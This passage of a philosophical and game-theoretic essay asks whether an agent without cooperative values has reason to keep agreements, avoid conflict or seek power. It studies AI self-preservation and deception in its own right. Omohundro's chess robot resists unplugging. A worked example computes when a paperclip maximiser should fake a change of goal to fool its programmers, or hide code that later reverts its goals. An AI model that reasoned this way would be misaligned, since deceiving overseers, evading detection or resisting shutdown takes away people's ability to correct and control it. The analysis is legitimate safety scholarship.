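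The tunnelling calculation applies here almost unchanged. The chance that a theft will end cooperation deters the factory, whether or not anyone knows who the thief was. The factory does better to leave the ore alone if there is more than a one in nine chance that the town would respond to an unexplained theft by refusing to deal with anyone.

That chance is small in a large anonymous community, for the reason Wolitzky gives, but a big player is easier to deter. If the factory accounts for half of the town's trade, its thefts damage trust more, and it loses more when trust disappears.

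An agent also has good reason to take what it can now if it expects other people's cheating to ruin cooperation later. If there is a 30% chance each year that this will happen whatever the factory does, the factory's effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63. The risk of collapse would then deter the factory from stealing only if its theft had at least about a 59% chance of causing one.

Withdrawing cooperation from everyone is also a damaging punishment that falls mostly on the innocent, and an honest mistake can set it off. Vanderschraaf concedes that the Foole has no reason in advance to expect people to behave this way. The result shows that even a perfectly hidden cheat can have a selfish reason to be honest, but not that he usually has one.

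### Choosing a disposition

All these replies are attempts to make betrayal worse for the betrayer. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an egoist should instead change how it chooses. He uses "egoist" to mean an agent that always picks the option that best serves its own values, whatever they are, so the term covers the factory agent.

Gauthier imagines a woman who knows that she will face a situation like the prisoner's dilemma exactly once in her life, so a reputation for cooperating cannot benefit her. But suppose each player can see how the other is disposed to choose, and her partner cooperates only with cooperators. If she is an egoist, her partner sees this and defects, and with the payoffs used so far each gets 1. If she is disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, they both cooperate and each gets 3. If her partner is instead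 an egoist, she recognises this, defects and gets 1, the same as she would get if she were an egoist herself.

Gauthier later called an agent with this disposition a constrained maximiser, and an agent without it a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser passes up the 5 she could take from a cooperating partner, but that partner would not have cooperated if she were the sort of agent who takes it. So a straightforward maximiser who could choose her disposition would choose to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

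Gauthier disagrees with Hobbes here. A person who keeps her promises only to protect her future dealings "exhibits no real constraint" (*Morals by Agreement*, 1986, quoted in Zenzinger), and she will cheat when those dealings no longer matter. Gauthier also complained that Hobbes's solution is wasteful, because a society that relies on a sovereign to enforce agreements has to pay for him. As Zenzinger observes, Hobbes could answer that nothing cheaper is available.

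People can't see each other's dispositions perfectly, so in *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier asked how accurately they need to recognise them. Suppose a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained players who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained player meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her and exploits her. Suppose half the population is constrained.

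Everyone can count on 1/3 from mutual defection. Half of a constrained player's meetings are with her own kind, and in those she gains an extra 1/3 with probability *p*. The other half are with straightforward players, and there she loses 1/3 with probability *q*. Her average is

1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.

A straightforward player gains an extra 2/3 when he exploits someone, which happens with probability *q* in the half of his meetings that are with constrained players. His average is

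1/3 + *q*/3.

The constrained player does better when *p*/6 is greater than *q*/6 + *q*/3, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained players cooperate successfully in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward players, they average 0.411 and the straightforward players average 0.400. With the factory's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required ratio falls to 2.5.

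The ratio depends heavily on how many constrained players there are. With Gauthier's payoffs it is 1 plus 1 divided by their share of the population:

| Share of the population that is constrained | *p* must be more than |
|---|---|
| **90%** | 2.1 times *q* |
| **50%** | 3 times *q* |
| **10%** | 11 times *q* |
| **1%** | 101 times *q* |

When constrained players are rare, they have to be almost impossible to fool. Gauthier accepted this. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden quotes his concession that constrained maximisation would not be advantageous "in a world of Fooles". Sugden interprets Gauthier as proving only that the disposition is better if people can read each other well enough and enough of them already have it. Gauthier relies on informal speculation for the claim that real people meet those conditions.

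A community of constrained maximisers can sustain itself, then, and so can a community of Fooles. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that the case for becoming constrained may work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. If the others are also rational and choosing their dispositions, each agent has to guess what the others will become, and the, problem of picking an equilibrium arises again for dispositions as it did for actions.

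### Pretending to be constrained

An obvious objection is that an egoist would do even better by pretending to be constrained. Constrained players would trust it as they trust each other, and it could exploit them when that suited it. In the model, pretence raises *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and half the population is constrained, constrained players lose their advantage once straightforward players exploit them in 30% of meetings between the two.

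Gauthier claims only that nobody has shown that pretence is always advantageous, because other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. He also expects constrained players to get better at recognising each other, since they gain so much from it. But those who want to exploit them have a reason to improve too, and his argument doesn't establish which side will improve faster.

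Deceiving others is a strain for people, who blush and forget which lies they have told. A machine might not have this trouble, but it may be possible to read the rules by which some machines choose, which nobody can do with a person. So for artificial agents the objection depends on how well others can inspect them, and Gauthier's evidence about ordinary human beings does little to support or weaken it.

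### When the moment comes

Suppose the agent really has acquired the disposition, and it has worked. The town has delivered the last of the power, the ore is within reach, and the two will never deal with each other again. Is it rational for the agent to leave the ore alone?

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to keep agreements, because having it benefits the agent. The second is that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics can accept the first step and reject the second.

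Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention at midnight, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not arrange an outside incentive to drink it, such as a bet with a friend, or have yourself hypnotised.

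By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. The factory agent is in a similar position when it makes its promise, if the town can read its intentions. It would gain by intending to keep its word, but it foresees that it will have no reason to keep it.

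On Gauthier's view, the rational person forms the intention and then drinks, since people who choose this way gain a million dollars and are ill for only a day. His critics reply that a useful disposition can still produce irrational acts. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens a man to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but the mad things he does under its influence are still irrational. Kavka also described a version of his puzzle with a deadly toxin, which makes drinking even harder to defend.

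The critics seem right about an agent that always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility from now on. It takes the ore, and a town that could read its intentions would never have supplied the power. But for predicting what agents do, whether its conduct would count as rational matters less than whether an agent can turn itself into one that will keep its word. The billionaire forbids outside help, but real agents can often get it. For example, the factory could leave a large deposit with a third party or let the town install a switch that shuts the machines down.

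Zenzinger points out that the disposition also has to be permanent. If the agent can drop it as easily as it took it up, it will drop it as soon as the town has done its part, and the town can foresee that. Zenzinger supplies the further argument Gauthier needs, which is that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is also rational to do what makes it effective, including giving up the power to change it. This is plausible for an agent that can give up that power, but it doesn't show that any particular agent can, or that the agent can prove to others that it has.

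Gauthier at first applied the same reasoning about dispositions to threats, including nuclear ones. If it pays to be disposed to retaliate, then on this view it is rational to retaliate even after deterrence has failed and retaliation does no good. He later revised this position, and Kavka questioned whether Gauthier could give up the argument about threats and keep the one about promises. An agent that follows the reasoning consistently may keep its agreements but also be committed to extortion.

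### Programs that read each other

Recognition can be exact when the players act through computer programs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player in a single prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's text as input. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection, so neither can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for these games. It needs no repetition but, like the original theorem, permits lopsided bargains. The simple program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other's text makes it defect. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate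 with them, however it is written. These results all assume that each player runs the program it shows.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent might go further and change what it wants, like the one in Bostrom's example that adopts the goal of honouring its commitments. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason about any subject, might do this to win other agents' trust. Their example is a paperclip maximiser whose programmers fear it and may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it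 expects to make more paperclips that way than by keeping its original goal.

This is surprising because an agent normally has good reason to protect its goals. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would judge the switch by how many paperclips it would produce, and would almost always keep its current goal. If kind behaviour produces more paperclips, the agent could apparently behave kindly without changing its goal.

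An agent may have reason to change its goal because others may react to the goal itself. Miller and his co-authors imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless you change what you want. They say such a change will usually require that the agent expects it to serve its old goal, that the agent cares how others treat it, and that others can observe its goals at least in part.

Suppose the agent would make 100 million paperclips if the programmers left it alone with its old goal, but there is an 80% chance that they will switch it off. Openly keeping the old goal therefore yields 20 million on average. With the new goal, the agent is safe and makes 60 million, so it changes. But it could also fake the change. If the programmers have a 30% chance of detecting this and switching it off, faking yields 70 million on average, so the agent fakes. If they have a 50% chance, faking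 yields 50 million, so the agent really changes. In this example, the agent fakes only if the programmers' chance of catching it is below 40%.

Because an agent could fake a change of goal, Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to counterfeit. They also describe a partial deception, in which the agent does change its goal but first hides code that will later change it back. The changed agent doesn't want to go back, so it will spend resources looking for that code. Partners who suspect the trick will trust the agent less, which makes changing its goal less worthwhile.

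The ability to rewrite its own goals can also weaken an agent's incentive to protect its reputation. An agent that cheats today could rewrite itself tomorrow and win back the trust it lost, so others will be less confident that concern for its reputation keeps it honest. If everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so is also a reason to distrust it.

The agent also wouldn't necessarily make itself honest in everything. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, and the attacker will leave the castle alone. When the agent is silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and only raids the surrounding fields. If the agent loses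 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, its average loss is 50 if it can't lie and 10 if it can.

The goals most useful to an agent may not be kind. When splitting $100, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will often get its $80, although two such agents who meet will get nothing. An agent that wants revenge for its own sake will deter attackers. An agent may also make itself trustworthy towards its allies and ruthless towards everyone else.

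Miller and colleagues conclude that intelligence and final goals aren't fully independent, because cleverer agents would change their goals in different ways. They reject what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any pairing of the two is possible in any given environment. They keep the weak version, that almost every pairing is possible in some environment. They expect an agent that quickly becomes stronger than everyone around it to keep its original goal, because it has nobody to reassure. People dealing with such an agent would most need its good will, but the argument gives them no reason to expect any.

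The paper offers informal examples without a general model or experiment, so it shows that changing goals can benefit an agent but gives little indication of how often it would. Its weakest point is probably the requirement that others can observe the agent's goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show its code, or submit to a program that reads the code and reveals only the goals. This is easier to imagine for a machine with an explicit utility function than for a neural network, whose goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers. They add that an agent's actions will also reveal its goals, but an agent that wants to hide its goals can choose its actions to mislead observers.

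### Whether the changed agent still lacks cooperative values

Leaving a deposit or accepting a shutdown switch changes a factory's payoffs but not its goal, so the factory has not acquired cooperative values. The same is true of a player who submits one of Tennenholtz's programs.

The rewritten paperclip maximiser, by contrast, now has cooperative values, as Bostrom's agent does, whatever its reason for acquiring them. People change like this too. Someone may take up the piano to please a parent and still play for love of it forty years later. One test is what the agent does once the original reason has gone. In Miller and colleagues' story, the agent eventually becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to.

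Gauthier's constrained maximiser is harder to classify. She ranks outcomes as she did before, and would still get more of what she values by exploiting her partner. The constraint applies to her choices rather than her values, so one could say that her final goals haven't changed. Gauthier insists that she is no longer an egoist, because what counts is the principle she now acts on, not her reason for adopting it. His view seems better, because she keeps an agreement even when doing so brings no later benefit. That is hard to distinguish from valuing agreements for their own sake, though only agreements with others like her.

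If that is right, these arguments support the rationality claim by showing that an agent without cooperative values can have good reason to acquire some. Once it has acquired them, its good conduct is no longer evidence about how agents without such values behave.

The values the paperclip maximiser acquires are likely to be narrow. At first it is concerned only with its programmers. It extends that concern to the rest of humanity because outsiders might also switch it off, but that reason doesn't cover anyone who can neither threaten nor help it.

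New goals can also be bargained away. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips under their mixed goals, and so the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser could have guarded against this by refusing in advance any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But an agent that protects its old goal in this way may also want an easy way to return to that goal, and a thumbtack maximiser that suspected this would have less reason to join the alliance.

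## When a longer future favours conflict

Most of the reasons for good behaviour given so far assume that the town can still cut the factory's power after being cheated. If the factory could leave the town unable to retaliate or recover, that safeguard would disappear. The winner of such a fight benefits for as long as it survives, so an agent that cares more about later years has more reason to start one.

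### Fighting once to stop paying for arms

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) sets out a simple model of this kind. Suppose the factory and the town both claim the power station, whose output is worth 100 a year. Each spends 30 a year on guards because it can't trust the other. If they split the output every year, each gets 50 and has 20 left after paying its guards. Either side can start a fight instead, and because they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning. The fight destroys 30 of that year's output. After that, the loser never gets any of the output, while the winner gets the full 100 every year and no longer needs guards.

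In the year of the fight, each side expects half of the remaining 70, minus the 30 it spent on guards, which comes to 5. In every later year it expects half of 100, or 50. Compared with splitting, fighting costs each side 15 this year and gains it 30 in every later year. It is the better choice when

30 × δ/(1 − δ) > 15,

which means a discount factor, δ, above 1/3. The totals for each side are:

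| Discount factor | Split and stay armed | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 5 |
| **0.5** | 40 | 55 |
| **0.75** | 80 | 155 |

More generally, a fight costs the two sides together whatever it destroys, and it saves them their total spending on arms in every later year. The critical discount factor is

destruction / (total arming cost + destruction),

which here is 30/(60 + 30) = 1/3. If the fight destroyed 80 instead of 30, the critical value would be 80/140, or about 0.57. If guards cost each side only 1 a year, it would be 30/32, or about 0.94, and it approaches 1 as the cost of arming approaches zero. Peace is then almost free, so the two sides would save almost nothing by ending their rivalry.

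These sums assume that each side cares only about its average payoff. A side that disliked risk might take the certain 20 a year even at a high discount factor. The factory agent values every paperclip equally, so risk alone doesn't deter it.

Patience favours conflict more strongly when McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose how heavily to arm, because a longer future makes the station more valuable to win. Suppose a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. By their formula, each side spends 17.5 a year on guards if only the present year counts, 30 at a discount factor of 1/3 and 42.5 at 1/2. So patience makes peace more expensive, and it also gives more weight to the later savings from a fight.

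Powell (2006) describes a similar choice for states that must keep paying to deter an attack. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

A known last round encourages settlement here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it undermines cooperation. Both sides settle in the last year because eliminating a rival would bring no later benefit. If two equally important years remain, they fight in the first, since fighting destroys 30 but saves them 60 in the second. Garfinkel and Skaperdas had already shown in 2000, with a fixed number of rounds, that the lasting advantage from winning can lead fully informed rivals to fight.

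If neither side paid for guards, each would get 50 a year, which is even better and beats fighting at any discount factor. But the folk theorem doesn't apply to this deal, because it relies on the victim punishing a breach, which an eliminated player can't do. Seizing the station from a disarmed rival also brings a lasting profit, so a more patient side is more tempted to attack. If each side knew that the other cared about its rival's survival, or kept agreements for their own sake, neither would need guards.

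### A side that is losing strength

The rivals in that model stay equal, but political scientists have paid more attention to rivals whose relative strength is changing. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the puzzle that war destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some agreement that both sides prefer to it. They may miss it because each has private information and an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, where a deal would benefit both sides but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it later. This problem can arise even when both sides understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

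Suppose the station's output is worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so all the output from now on is worth 10. If the town fought today, it would have a 0.7 chance of winning the station for good. The factory is building machines that will reduce this chance to 0.3 from next year on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. If the town attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

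From next year, the factory will have the 0.7 chance, so it will be able to get 6 by fighting. It won't honour any agreement that gives it less than 6 out of the 10, which means it can't credibly promise the town more than 4. Even if the factory also hands over all of this year's output, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the town, so the town does better to attack.

The attack leaves the factory with an expected 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so together they get 8 out of a possible 10. An agreement that gave the town 65% of the output every year would be worth 6.5 to the town and 3.5 to the factory, which is more than either gets from the attack. But next year the factory could get 6 by fighting instead of 3.5 by keeping the agreement, and the town can foresee this. A factory that valued keeping agreements enough to give up the extra 2.5, and could prove it, would avoid being attacked.

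The town may fight even if it doesn't expect the stronger factory to attack. As Fearon points out, a declining side may fight to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept.

Here too, greater patience makes peace harder. At a discount factor of 0.8, all future output is worth only 5. Attacking is then worth 2.5 to the town, while waiting could be worth as much as 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3, so a peaceful bargain is possible. With these numbers, it stops being possible once the discount factor rises above about 0.84.

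The speed of the shift also matters. Powell shows that bargaining must break down when one side's payoff from fighting rises in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the factory's payoff from fighting is 2 today and 6 next year, which is worth 5.4 today. That is a rise of 3.4, while avoiding a fight today would save only 2.

If the town's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, the factory could credibly promise enough to make waiting worth up to 7.75 to the town, compared with 6 from attacking. But in Fearon's version of the model, the rising side makes all the demands and leaves the other only what it could get by fighting. The town would then get 5.5 from next year on, so waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, and it would attack. The factory's inability to promise restraint can thus cause a war even when the shift in strength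 is small.

An agent without cooperative values has good reason to keep the peace for now if it is growing stronger, and the danger then comes from others who foresee its growth. If it is losing strength, it has a reason to attack while it can. The prediction that rising powers will avoid war is not wholly reliable even for states. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, contrary to what the models of Fearon and Powell predict.

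### Striking first

Even if neither side is growing stronger, an advantage to attacking first can cause the same trouble. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A longer future doesn't help, because the victim of the first shot may never get to respond.

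Suppose the station is again worth 10 in total, and whichever side attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning it, at a cost of 1. Each side can expect 6 from attacking first, and no division of 10 gives both of them that much. At a lower discount factor of 0.7, the station is worth only 3.33 in total, so each side can expect 1.33 from attacking first, less than the 1.67 from an even split. Peace becomes impossible above a discount factor of 0.8, because no division then gives both sides as much as they expect from attacking first.

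Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. But some advantages to the attacker may favour peace. Fearon observes that weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely can make war less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. Trager (2024) also argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

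### How rivals might avoid the fight

In McBride and Skaperdas's basic model, a fight does the same damage however heavily the two sides arm. Smith, Houser and colleagues object in *The Costs of Conflict* that a fist fight would then destroy as much as a tank battle. Following earlier work by Chang and Luo, they let the damage rise in proportion to the arms. Doubling arms then doubles both the cost of staying at peace and the damage from fighting, and the two effects cancel out.

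More rounds still favour fighting in their model, unless each unit spent on arms would destroy more than one unit of output a year. Because damage is permanent, peace is then better however long the game lasts.

Limits on arms also help, as long as each side can check that the other is observing them and can notice a secret build-up early enough to respond. In McBride and Skaperdas's example, cutting each side's spending on guards from 30 to 10 raises the critical discount factor from 1/3 to 0.6. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) finds that states can limit arms only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because beyond some point one of them would rather attack. High spending is also dangerous, because arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the side that pays for it, which gives its rival reason to arm more heavily too.

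Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, ask when two rivals could do without arms, even if they meet only once. In their model, a token force is enough to defeat an unarmed rival. Suppose each side produces 50, half of which can be seized. An attacker keeps its own secure 25 and takes all 50 of the seizable output, 25 from each side, for a total of 75 before damage. It does better to leave its rival alone only if war would destroy at least a third of that total.

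Inequality makes unarmed peace harder. If the town produces 70 and the factory 30, attacking would get the factory 65 before damage, so war would have to destroy at least 54% to deter it. If war destroys 40%, the factory attacks. The town could prevent this by unconditionally giving the factory about 13 beforehand. The factory would then have 43, slightly more than it could get by attacking. The transfer is also in the town's own interest, because it would keep 57, about twice what it could expect from a war.

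Such gifts can't help if war does so little damage, or output is so insecure, that even equal rivals would attack each other. War is also always an equilibrium in this model, so the two sides still have to coordinate on peace.

A third party could enforce an agreement that the rivals can't enforce themselves. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count of 26 countries without armies, seven of which have treaties with a protector. *Engineering Peace* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes research suggesting that armed peacekeepers often succeed, but at great cost, while merely giving the two sides information fails.

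McBride and Skaperdas expect players who value the future more to invest more in courts and similar institutions. This is plausible, but running costs matter. Suppose the factory and the town could build a court for 20 and run it for 10 a year, and would then need no guards. Compared with staying armed, the court costs 20 this year and saves 50 in every later year, while a fight costs 30 and saves 60. The court has the higher expected total if the discount factor is below 0.5, and the fight does if it is above 0.5. Very patient rivals would choose the court only if it cost almost nothing to run, if they disliked the risk of losing, or if the court could punish an attacker.

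When one side is growing stronger, it can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. In the earlier example, suppose the factory builds fewer machines, so that the town's chance of winning falls only to 0.5. The factory could then credibly promise the town enough to make waiting worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, more than the 6 from attacking. The factory also gains, because it can keep up to 4 and would expect only 2 if the town attacked. This works only if the town can verify that the factory won't build the other machines later.

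Concessions are harder to make when the disputed good is a source of strength, because giving up part of it weakens a side in the next round of bargaining. Fearon showed in 1996 that this need not lead to war. As Powell explains the result, the stronger side can make small demands one at a time if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Every demand leaves the weaker side exactly as well off as if it had fought, so fighting never breaks out. This peace is consistent with the rationality claim but gives little support to the ethics claim, since the weaker side gets no more from it than from war.

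Gradual concessions can fail if one of them suddenly changes the odds of winning a war, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of everything, the change may have to be large for concessions to fail. In one version of his model, if war destroys a fifth, the chance of winning must jump by at least 0.25.

### When patience favours peace instead

Patience favours peace when cheating brings a brief gain and the victim can punish the cheater for a long time afterwards. But it makes fighting more attractive when victory brings a lasting gain, the loser can't retaliate, and the alternative is a burdensome peace or one whose terms will soon get worse.

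Many real fights leave the loser weakened but not eliminated. McBride and Skaperdas report that their result can still hold if a side has to lose a series of small fights before it drops out. But if only one fight in ten is decisive and the other nine leave both sides armed as before, the critical discount factor in their numerical example rises from 1/3 to about 0.83. If the loser could always come back, fighting would save nothing on arms and patience would no longer favour it. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, concede a similar point about their own model, where defeat ends the loser's ability to fight.

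How long the damage lasts also matters. The fight over the power station reduces one year's output by 30, a loss that patient players soon recover. If it reduced output by 30 in every later year as well, the critical discount factor would rise to 0.5. If the permanent loss were 60 a year or more, the two sides would never fight, because the damage would cancel all the savings on guards.

The same is true of a declining power. As the total value of the station grows, the town's war cost of 1 becomes trivial. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed share of the output. Under that assumption, if the declining power's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, even extremely patient rivals fight only if war destroys less than about 29% of the output.

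Finally, the station is worth just as much to the winner without the loser. If the factory and the town also each gained 30 a year from trading things that neither could seize, a fight would cost each side as much in lost trade every year as it saved. Garfinkel and Syropoulos study rival groups that share access to a world market, and find that large gains from trade can favour a settlement. But giving more weight to the future still makes open conflict more likely to be the only equilibrium, even when both groups would be better off settling.

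## What the power-seeking arguments establish

The rivals in these models of conflict fight over something both happen to want, such as a power station. Several writers on AI have argued that the danger is much more general, because almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and get rid of whatever could stop it. If they are right, the factory agent would want the farmland even if its goal had nothing to do with paperclips.

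### Omohundro's chess robot

The standard example, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is a robot with one seemingly harmless goal, to win chess games. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to resist unplugging. If it expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that nothing in the robot's goal counts against murder.

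The robot also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if somebody gave it the goal of playing checkers too. More computing power and money would improve its game, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The argument depends on an agent pursuing its goal consistently, and Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why he expects this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and other agents can take money from anyone with preferences like these. A machine that could rewrite itself would want to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses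 all bets, loses little from a few inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

Omohundro lists trade as only one way of getting what others have, alongside "manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". His argument gives a machine reason to choose trade over murder only if trade takes fewer resources or carries less risk. He compares the chess robot to a human sociopath and notes that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. He therefore recommends a similar legal system for machines, as well as giving them cooperative goals. He also suggests that pressure from others could change a machine's goals. A criminal machine might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment, and a very poor one might take payment to adopt a marketer's goals.

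### Bostrom's five means

Bostrom lists five things that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue: survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them, since each count makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. An agent that cares only about one small region of space could use material from everywhere else to defend it. Bostrom also argues that an advanced civilisation would need very few resources to expand, because a single self-copying space probe could gradually collect much of the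 reachable universe.

These examples mostly concern an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom says that agents that can't expand easily, or that compete with others of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. He also observes that humans are both potential threats to an agent with no serious rivals and physical resources for it.

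He also stresses that the thesis predicts what agents will pursue but not how. An agent that wants more iron might open a mine, buy from a neighbour or invade one.

### Counting open options

Later theorists tried to turn these arguments into proofs, and much of the mathematics rests on a simple idea. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can later choose between B, C and D. If we know nothing about its goal, we have no reason to think any of the four is more likely than the others to be its favourite. There is then a three in four chance that its favourite is on the right, so it will probably go right. If A is shutdown, the agent will probably avoid it.

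Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in 2021, which Thorstad explains in detail. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for "most" rewards. Moving there also tends to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach the same places by a third route.

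"Most" here means that if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. Shutdown does badly in this comparison because it leads only to itself.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. Their agent moves resources between regions of the universe, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent puts in and also produces something new. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but eventually generate at least as much.

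Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that its best strategy leaves idle. Then at least one of its best strategies takes something from the region. If the proceeds also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy takes something from the region. This can still hold if the agent cares a little about the region. If the worst it could do to the farmland would lower its utility by 5, and the ore would raise its utility elsewhere by 8, it takes the ore.

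The same paper gives a toy example in which each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants ones. It can burn a digit for a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a zero to a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere to change, it burns all the digits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one. In a region it does care about, it burns digits or turns them into ones until at most one zero is left. In both cases, residents who liked the original pattern would lose it.

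These results make different assumptions about patience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares only about how things stand at the end, so it loses nothing by waiting. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for any discount factor below 1, but they conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense only for discount factors close to 1. The restriction makes sense because an agent usually has to give something up before it gains resources. For example, an agent that stops work for a year to double its output afterwards gains only if its discount factor is above 0.5.

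Bostrom adds that discounting wouldn't stop an expansion already under way. It reduces the present value of the resources a probe will collect in a hundred million years, but it reduces the present value of the resources needed to launch that probe by the same factor.

### Tarsney's definitions

Tarsney tries to prove something similar with fewer assumptions. His agent works through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives it a set of probabilities for those outcomes, called a lottery. The agent's goal is random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, every ranking of outcomes is possible, and it prefers some outcomes to others.

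He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Something is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to pick the one with more of it. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. Whether power is convergent in these senses depends on how one defines it:

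| An option gives more power if … | Convergence |
|---|---|
| **Inclusion:** it offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| **Interiority:** it lets the agent improve on each of the other's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| **Permuted inclusion:** it would pass the inclusion test if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak |
| **Permuted interiority:** it would pass the interiority test if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict |

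Survival roughly fits the inclusion definition because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, which a surviving agent could probably also get by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since the agent can always ignore it. Money or energy can fit the interiority definition if it helps with any goal at all.

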